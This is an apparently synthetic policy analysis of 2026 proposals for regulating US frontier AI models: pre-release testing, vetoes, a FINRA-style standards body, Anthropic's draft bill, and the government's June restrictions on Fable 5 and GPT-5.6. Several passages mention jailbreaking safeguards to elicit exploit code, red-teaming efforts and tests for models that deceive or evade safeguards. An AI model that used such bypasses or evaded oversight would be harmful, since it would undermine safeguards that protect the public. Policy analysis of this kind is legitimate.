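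Finally, the law would link the pace of development to progress in safety. If a model's capabilities passed a threshold and its safeguards had not kept up, the authorities could stop the company from training or deploying it. Reports differ on who could block a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says the government could, while Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says licensed private testers could too. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told Business Standard that nobody could enforce the thresholds yet because, as Amodei concedes, the necessary measures of capability are still in development.

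Amodei did not think voluntary promises were enough. He welcomed the White House accord of September but argued that a single company that broke its commitments could put the public at risk, InfoCom reports. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they had obeyed the safety law, whereas David Sacks wanted liability to replace approval.

Amodei still rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to go further, with a bill he shares with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January. They may be more receptive to both ideas, but Trump could still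 veto whatever they pass.

### Altman and Brockman on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They argued that even a system that shared human values perfectly could slip out of control if people no longer understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

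OpenAI proposed to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Diario TI reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with its internal code.

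The essay does not imply government permission before launch. It resembles a licence in that the developer must make its case before going ahead, but Altman and Brockman did not give any government body the job of deciding. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted AI developers to agree on the limits. They left open who would check that a company had kept to them and what would happen if it had not. The thresholds also concern how capable a model becomes, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

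If Congress put an agency in charge of these thresholds, the agency could stop a company from building a model at all, which would be stricter than a launch licence. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, so OpenAI may yet give government a part in it. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries and said that the United States should lead.

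### Academic arguments for approval

Governments often regulate a technology only after a disaster. The United States created the FAA in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms after unemployment had peaked at 10%. Mark and Scher (2025) used these examples in *Governing AI R&D* to argue that AI needs rules before a disaster happens. A country can recover from an air crash or a recession and then write better rules, but it may not recover if it loses control of a system more intelligent than people. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of this outcome.

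The argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Mark and Scher acknowledged in 2025 that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to a nuclear bomb's. The cyberattacks that alarmed Amodei a year later make the danger less speculative, but they were far from catastrophic.

Mark and Scher examined approval regulation, their term for requiring a developer to get permission before training a model, publishing its parameters or opening it to customers online. They drew on three agencies. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately. The FDA follows a drug from early research until after it goes on sale, so a similar AI regulator would have several chances to notice a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permits to build and run a reactor, as well as features that prevent accidents. For AI, such features could include keeping a model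 on computers with no outside connection.

Other recent proposals would introduce approval more gradually or apply it more narrowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first share their own test results and that independent bodies later do the testing. Regulators might eventually decide whether to authorise release. A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This is less severe than a refusal, but a developer facing repeated requests can't tell when it will be able to launch.

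*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would have regulators approve each use of an AI system separately, with a score for its risks, alignment, effects on others, controls and openness to audit. The paper mainly argues that other safety-critical technologies need certification before use. Without certification, regulators can act only after something goes wrong and insurers cannot price the risk. Separate approval might suit a hospital's diagnostic tool but would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list all its uses on launch day.

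Government approval of models would not stop someone else from building a dangerous one if the method were public, so Mark and Scher also considered classifying AI research, as the United States classified nuclear research after the Second World War. Physicists had begun withholding papers voluntarily in 1940. One withheld paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it.

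Classification would be harder to defend in court than approval. American courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher thought a licence requirement for releasing models would probably survive a legal challenge, even if courts treated models as speech, so long as the law set clear standards, ensured prompt decisions and access to the courts, and required the government to justify any refusal. This answers Castro's comparison with censorship more fully than supporters of approval usually do.

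Approval regulation ordinarily requires the developer to show that its product is safe. If models counted as speech, the government would instead have to justify keeping one off the market. That would weaken an approval system, because a model would probably be released when neither side could prove much. Mark and Scher expected courts not to protect a model's parameters as speech, but no Supreme Court ruling had settled the question.

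They also concluded that Congress would have to pass a law. NIST has no power to compel anyone, and the Defense Production Act, which Biden relied on, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence. Even with a new law, the agency's rules might arrive too late. White House review of a draft rule can take up to 90 days. Public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule, and a second review can add another 90. An ordinary rule could therefore take eight months and a complex one a year, not counting the time needed to write it.

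Mark and Scher wanted Congress to exempt the agency from White House review, and noted that it could waive public comment too. That would help the agency keep up with new models. But public comment lets companies object before a bad rule takes effect, and Amodei wanted more protection against arbitrary decisions.

### If every developer waits

Supporters of a power to block answer the warning about competitiveness by arguing that a shared delay leaves the developers' relative positions unchanged. OpenAI's recent experience shows why a company might prefer a shared delay to waiting alone. NDTV Profit reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

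But OpenAI did pause, and Anthropic put off training its next model from November until January. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rich company can evidently wait for some weeks, so the claim that no developer can risk waiting alone is too strong. The better argument for a law is that a company cannot make a reckless competitor wait.

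A delay that keeps every company in its current position also benefits the leader. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race, and doubted that the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that rules only companies with armies of lawyers can manage would let the leaders keep others out. Amodei's threshold for computing power would exempt most small companies, but one that grew large enough to cross it would have to pass the tests just as it was catching up with the leaders.

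The answer does not work for developers outside the reach of American law. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Delaying every release by the same amount would shorten that lead only once, but delays to development would add up. At 30 to 45 days per generation of models, the delays would total four to six months after four generations, which could be anywhere from a third of the lead to all of it. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that American researchers get no help from older models and that Chinese developers are not slowed. Some Chinese progress may come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that progress would also slow if the better model came out later.

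Amodei would make up for the lost time by slowing China's progress. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and act against distillation and the theft of model parameters. His answer to the warning therefore requires both safety rules and export controls, but Congress could pass the safety rules alone.

An agreement with China would close the gap more reliably, but neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had imagined an international agreement coming before serious American regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* allows that it may be good to start in the US.

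A shared delay can also fail among American companies if the examiner is slow or unskilled. If an agency with few testers takes one model at a time, the company at the front of the queue launches weeks before the others. Wrongly blocking one developer helps all its rivals. If the examiner cannot recognise a dangerous model, every company waits with no gain in safety. Amodei himself noted in June that regulators often lack the information they need.

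Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the plan but doubted that its tests and audits would effectively constrain companies. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He said Anthropic had already written one safety framework for California's law while keeping another for its own use. Evaluators working inside the companies also had less access than employees, partly because the companies were protecting trade secrets.

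The fixed waiting period requires the least skill from examiners of any of Amodei's proposals. Officials would have to decide which models were capable enough to be subject to it, but after that they could just wait for the period to end, and it could be the same length for every developer. They would need more skill to decide whether to extend it.

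## The case for required tests and published rules without a veto

Some people in the industry think official discretion hurts developers more than regulation does, because developers can't plan for it. They want developers to know in advance which tests a model will face, how long the tests will take and what counts as a good result. They disagree about whether a bad result should be able to stop a launch. Some would let the developer launch anyway, while others would let the result block the launch, provided that the standard for passing was set beforehand.

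The imagined developer with a launch set for 1 April can plan around a published 30-day test. It can run similar tests itself in February, fix the problems it finds, and promise customers the model in April. If the decision depends on an official's judgment, the developer can only ask for permission, and a competitor with an equally dangerous model but better White House connections may get a different answer.

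### A licence with unknown requirements

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued in June 2026 that a licence with unknown requirements is about the worst arrangement possible. When Trump signed the June order, Ball had predicted that its voluntary tests would become a licence in practice, and he thought the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. He therefore expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. He doubted they would write a good one soon, because he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI.

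Ball was too pessimistic about the refusals. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But his main complaint still holds, because a company that negotiates its way to a release learns little about what officials will want next time.

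Ball also thought the delays would be expensive, and not only because a model has just a few months of peak earnings. Companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. If investors stopped believing this, he warned, the panic could spread to the power and manufacturing projects that depend on demand from AI. He added that developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use them. These objections apply to any long delay, even a predictable one, and only his point about unknown requirements is specifically about discretion.

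Ball was due to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures on 6 July. He disclosed the move in the essay and said the essay did not represent the company's views. He is also affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the kind of independent checks he recommended. He wanted the government to license private auditors, who would verify that each company followed its own safety plan. Private bodies could pay more than the government and buy computing power faster, and foreign governments might trust them more. Ball admitted that checking a company against its own plan is a modest test, but he thought the companies were currently best placed to write the plans.

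Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, made a similar complaint. He said there was "a real need for a formal process" to replace releases by "a one-off license". The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that companies were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated with export controls. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, called the administration's approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed this on its failure to hire experts earlier.

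A licence with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would address most of these complaints, so they support fixed rules more than they support leaving the release decision with developers.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI made the case for tests without a veto on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once the centre had enough expertise, Congress would require the most capable frontier models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The testers would examine what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked, and how much risk remained despite them. Congress would also need thresholds for when a new version of a tested model needed retesting, so that a small update did not restart the process. OpenAI did not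 propose any figures.

CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block" a release. The developer would decide whether to release, then publish the findings and its response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or computers, the developer could launch without penalty.

OpenAI's deadline would let the imagined developer launch on 1 April even if a queue at CAISI meant that nobody in government had finished testing the model. The burden of understaffing at CAISI would therefore shift from the developer to the public. Developers would also have less reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget, and opponents of testing could defeat the requirement just by keeping the centre underfunded.

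OpenAI explained only briefly why CAISI should have no veto. It argued that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually, and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". These are sensible reasons to withhold a veto from CAISI now, while it is short of money and has no permanent head, but weaker reasons to withhold one from a well-funded agency later. OpenAI also wrote that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the safeguards, but its plan would let a company release a model that the government's own testers had warned against.

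Ball called the plan reasonable when it came out. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Ball thought a civilian agency that kept most of its testing unclassified would be less likely to become a licensing body than the classified process in Trump's order. Ball is probably right, because a developer can't prepare for a test whose contents it may not see.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the blueprint and found that many depended on things that did not exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Even cyber and biological abilities lack agreed tests. OpenAI expected CAISI to develop these methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. The blueprint also left "severe risk" undefined,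 although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term. The institute compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

The institute worried most about timing. OpenAI wanted the federal framework to replace state laws on the same dangers, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Congress can override state laws immediately, but building a competent tester takes years. If one bill did both, the state laws could disappear long before the federal tests worked. OpenAI wrote that the override should come with the federal framework "in place", but that could mean when the law passes or when CAISI is ready. Congress could solve this by delaying the override until CAISI had shown that it could complete evaluations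 on time.

The institute also questioned the blueprint's reliance on private assessors for regular checks inside companies. It thought government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. Ball's arguments about pay and speed favor private assessors, and CAISI's recent troubles support his view for now.

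### Hassabis's standards body

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a private regulator, paid for by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Developers would publish their own safety frameworks and, before each major release, formally confirm to the regulator that they had followed them. Outside auditors would check each year whether they had. The auditors might also test the models themselves, but only after the regulator had adopted technical standards. Google wanted the final audit reports to stay confidential, whereas OpenAI would publish CAISI's findings.

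Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power. It would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored high enough as frontier-class. It would then test those models for cyber, biological and other serious dangers, and for signs that they deceived people or tried to get around their safeguards.

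At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory quickly once they had proved effective and robust. A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A start-up that built a frontier model would presumably still have to take the tests.

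The second stage would still require permission before launch, but from another authority. A developer whose model failed could not sell it in the United States, just as if a government agency had refused a licence. The developer might still prefer Hassabis's version, because technical experts would apply a known test and politicians would be further from the decision. According to TechCentral, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly supported the plan, though Musk called it only a good starting point for discussions. Sam Altman's support is striking because he had told the Senate a year earlier that prior approval would be disastrous, but he may support the plan in general without supporting the second stage.

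The rules might also be less fixed than they sound. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months at first, so a developer that spent six months on a model could face two new versions before it finished. Some change is unavoidable, because tests become outdated as models improve. The body would also keep some test questions secret to stop companies training for them. It could still publish the standard, just as a driving examiner can publish the rules of the road without revealing the route. A deadline for the decision and a way to appeal would matter more to developers, and Hassabis proposed neither for the compulsory stage. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger grew, which would require a great deal of judgment and delay the next model as well as the finished one.

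A regulator that depends on the industry's money also risks regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. Leading developers could, for example, favour tests that their models already pass. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, which would help if the companies did not choose its members. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". According to TechCentral, a passing grade would not remove the government's export-control powers, so officials could still stop a model that the standards body had approved.

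Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected any review before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that he instead wanted companies to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. This might eliminate the release delay, but testers who saw only an unfinished model could miss abilities it acquired later.

### Anthropic's draft bill

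Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a judge. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had shown it to congressional offices. Dario Amodei had asked in June for a federal power to block dangerous releases, but Anthropic was much more cautious in the draft about giving officials that power.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each large developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. The harm would have to exceed the bill's thresholds for damage or casualties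 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but objected that evaluators would need no licence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock expected them to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Even if Anthropic chose a strict evaluator, its competitors might not. A ban on payment for a particular result would not prevent this, because a lenient evaluator could still win more contracts.

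Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected more strongly to the procedure for blocking a model. The department would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, while the draft listed no considerations in favor of suspension. Since the bill would also stop states from suspending models, Calvin thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law.

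Bullock offered a partial defence, arguing that the draft was weakest where a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse the law. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after its year of dealings with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. A judge would let a company in its position answer the accusation before losing its product.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, accepted some of the criticism. In a statement quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the bar for using the power should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers shopping for lenient evaluators, would reconsider the damage thresholds, and would rewrite the section on state laws. He also pointed out that the court could halt a company's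 internal use of a model as well as its release. By contrast, David Sacks objected that the bill would treat too many systems as frontier models and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

Mowshowitz thought officials should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He noted that the government had already done this to Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. Cimino said the bill would not change export controls or other national security powers. If so, it would not protect Anthropic from another export-control directive like the one in June, because an official who expected to lose in court could send one instead.

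### When a model fails the test

All of these plans need a way to handle a model that does badly on its tests. Suppose CAISI finds that the imagined developer's model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and that its safeguards are easy to remove. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer can publish these findings, explain why it disagrees, and launch on 1 April.

Publicity would still put pressure on the developer. A bank might not want to explain to its own regulator why it had bought the model, and the developer's insurer might raise its premiums. Ball expected effects like these for any company that lost its certification. These pressures work best on companies that sell to cautious customers. They would not deter someone who wanted to attack a power grid, who would be more likely to seek out the model after a public warning about its abilities.

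The developer would also have to think about lawsuits. If somebody used the model to cause a blackout, the victims could show that the government had warned the company, making it harder for the company to plead ignorance. OpenAI accepted that there should be no blanket protection from liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI had stated this only as a principle and left others to turn it into a workable standard. Ball suggested rewarding certified companies with legal protection, which would weaken the pressure that lawsuits put on them.

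OpenAI also proposes banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised evaluation. As written, the ban would penalise a developer for skipping the evaluation but not for failing it.

Mowshowitz, more realistically, wrote that if the warning was serious enough, national security officials would act whether or not the law told them to, and the companies would take the hint. The developer would then face a veto after all, with no published criteria, no deadline and perhaps no appeal. A required test could make this more likely by giving officials an alarming report. It's therefore hard to keep a system with required tests and no veto. Congress can either take away officials' other powers, which would leave nobody able to stop a truly dangerous release, or specify in law when they may step in.

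The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, takes the second course. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90, though the secretary could renew it. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million per violation per day. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill lets officials act without first convincing a judge, and it requires the private organisations that check developers to hold a licence. The bill was still in committee in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

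A power like this would not affect most launches, so it should burden developers much less than a licence for every model. But the government might use it too late. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. In September, senators were discussing a similar measure, a duty of care under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators also wanted a power to block unsafe models. "Reasonable" is vague, though, and a developer might again have to guess what officials wanted.

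Timing matters most for open-weight models. A developer might release a model on 1 April because the deadline had passed, and CAISI might then finish its test on 20 April and find a serious danger. An emergency order could still make the developer switch off a model on its own servers, but it couldn't recover copies of published parameters. Congress could keep OpenAI's deadline for hosted models and require a finished test, though not necessarily a pass, before anyone published a frontier model's parameters.

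## What the 2026 launch restrictions did to Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026 the Trump administration used existing powers to restrict the best models of two American developers. These episodes are the closest thing to a test of the industry's warning. OpenAI's case fits the warning better, because the company had to wait for officials before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Anthropic faced a recall, because it had already launched Fable 5 when officials stepped in.

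### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards against hackers. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer networks. US officials were able to examine the safeguards before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden tasks.

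The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It immediately barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

Officials did not detail their concern in the letter but explained it to Anthropic verbally. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards in the same way.

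Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It ran the same tests on older models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

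The company had a lot of money at stake and good reason to play the finding down, but its own publicity had made that harder. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners.

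To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, which makes the restored product slightly less useful to customers than it was before the controls.

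Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department had nevertheless ordered the model off the market.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before it announced the model on 26 June, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House. The company expected it might have to release the model in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of its proposed customers and officials gave feedback.

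OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but Altman wrote on X that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch that day. His post is unusually helpful because developers rarely announce launch dates in advance, so outsiders usually cannot tell how late a model is.

The administration gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials who included the Commerce and Treasury secretaries. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the wait made the model safer. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) also reports his view that government testing is good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that he expects the next release to go more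 smoothly.

OpenAI used the time to have people attack the model's safeguards for two more weeks before the general release. It had already used 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks. Some of what the testers found may have saved the company trouble later.

### How many days the companies lost

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, actual or planned | 9 June | 9 June, partners only | 26 June |
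| Start of restriction | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
| Partial access | None | 26 June, over 100 US organisations | 26 June, about 20 companies |
| General access | 1 July | Not intended for the public | 9 July |
| Days lost | 19 | 14 for the first US organisations to return | 13 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's waits were both shorter than the 30-day review in the June executive order. If a frontier model leads the market for about four months, OpenAI lost roughly 11% of that time and Anthropic 16%.

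The two delays also partly offset each other. Without any restrictions, Fable 5 would have been on sale for 17 days before the public could use GPT-5.6. It actually had 11 days, three in June and eight in July. Anthropic's head start shrank by six days rather than 19 because the government delayed its main competitor too. This did little for Anthropic's customers, but it supports the argument that a delay hurts a developer less when its rivals also have to wait.

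Neither company said the restrictions had delayed its next model, so the June cases are a better test of how such restrictions affect sales than of how they affect research.

### What is known of the August framework

The June restrictions were improvised because the agencies had not yet written the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. They finished it by the deadline at the start of August. The White House then declined to publish it and let only participating companies see the details.

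The framework is meant to follow the outline in the June order, including the window of up to 30 days, and to specify how officials must protect the model and the company's secrets. Agencies classify both the test and the score at which a model becomes covered, but may tell developers the score "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

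Three people familiar with the policy said that it would not apply to open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Officials could defend the exemption by arguing that open models were not yet as capable as the best American ones, and that many come from Chinese developers who would ignore an American request anyway. But the exemption is odd because officials would review models that a developer can switch off and skip the ones that nobody can recall. If open models catch up, an American developer could also avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, although it would then lose control over who sold access to the model.

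Even a company that wants to cooperate has trouble planning around the order. The American Enterprise Institute discussion *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up With AI* raised the question of whether the 30 days are calendar days or business days, which would make the period about six weeks. It was also unclear how soon the review would begin after a company came forward. Companies inside the process may have had answers by August, but start-ups that were not invited and banks wondering when they could buy the next model did not.

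Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test might help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the test classified but publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the whole arrangement, writing in a post that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

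### Voluntary testing or de facto licensing

The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC in July that any testing was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But CNBC's sources said that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. One said that developers would need explicit approval, through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, for the partners who get early access.

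Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also made the denial hard to believe. When he lifted the controls on Anthropic, he said in a post that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Adam Conner made the fullest version of the charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Conner argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step had created one. The administration had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI, having watched this happen, agreed two weeks later to a request it disliked. Conner thought the export controls worked as an implicit threat against every later model.

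He worried most about what a president could do with such a power in secret, and gave two hypothetical examples. Officials could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. In October he returned to the subject on the legal site Lawfare. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments.

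Conner wrote both critiques, and his think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but others with different politics agreed with much of what he said. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke of a "backdoor licensing regime". In a commentary written the day after the directive, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) predicted that developers would worry about other creative uses of old laws. It also doubted that export controls legally apply to AI models in this way.

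The events of June suggest that the critics are mostly right. Dario Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the government then forced him to withdraw it. After that, OpenAI's executives would have seen a serious risk in refusing the next request. The evidence after June is harder to interpret. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but the announcement doesn't show whether it wanted the government's help or feared the consequences of withholding access.

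Conner thought that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and he wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called for a statute on testing and approving frontier models, according to CyberScoop. Both men wanted a better form of government permission, so their complaints give little support to the industry's case against requiring permission.

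### The predictions of June

Anthropic had predicted that all new launches would halt if officials applied the same standard to every developer, but officials did not do so. By Anthropic's account, GPT-5.5 could find the flaws that had worried the government, yet it stayed on sale. OpenAI then released a more capable model within weeks. The inconsistent treatment avoided a general halt, which was better for the industry as a whole than for Anthropic.

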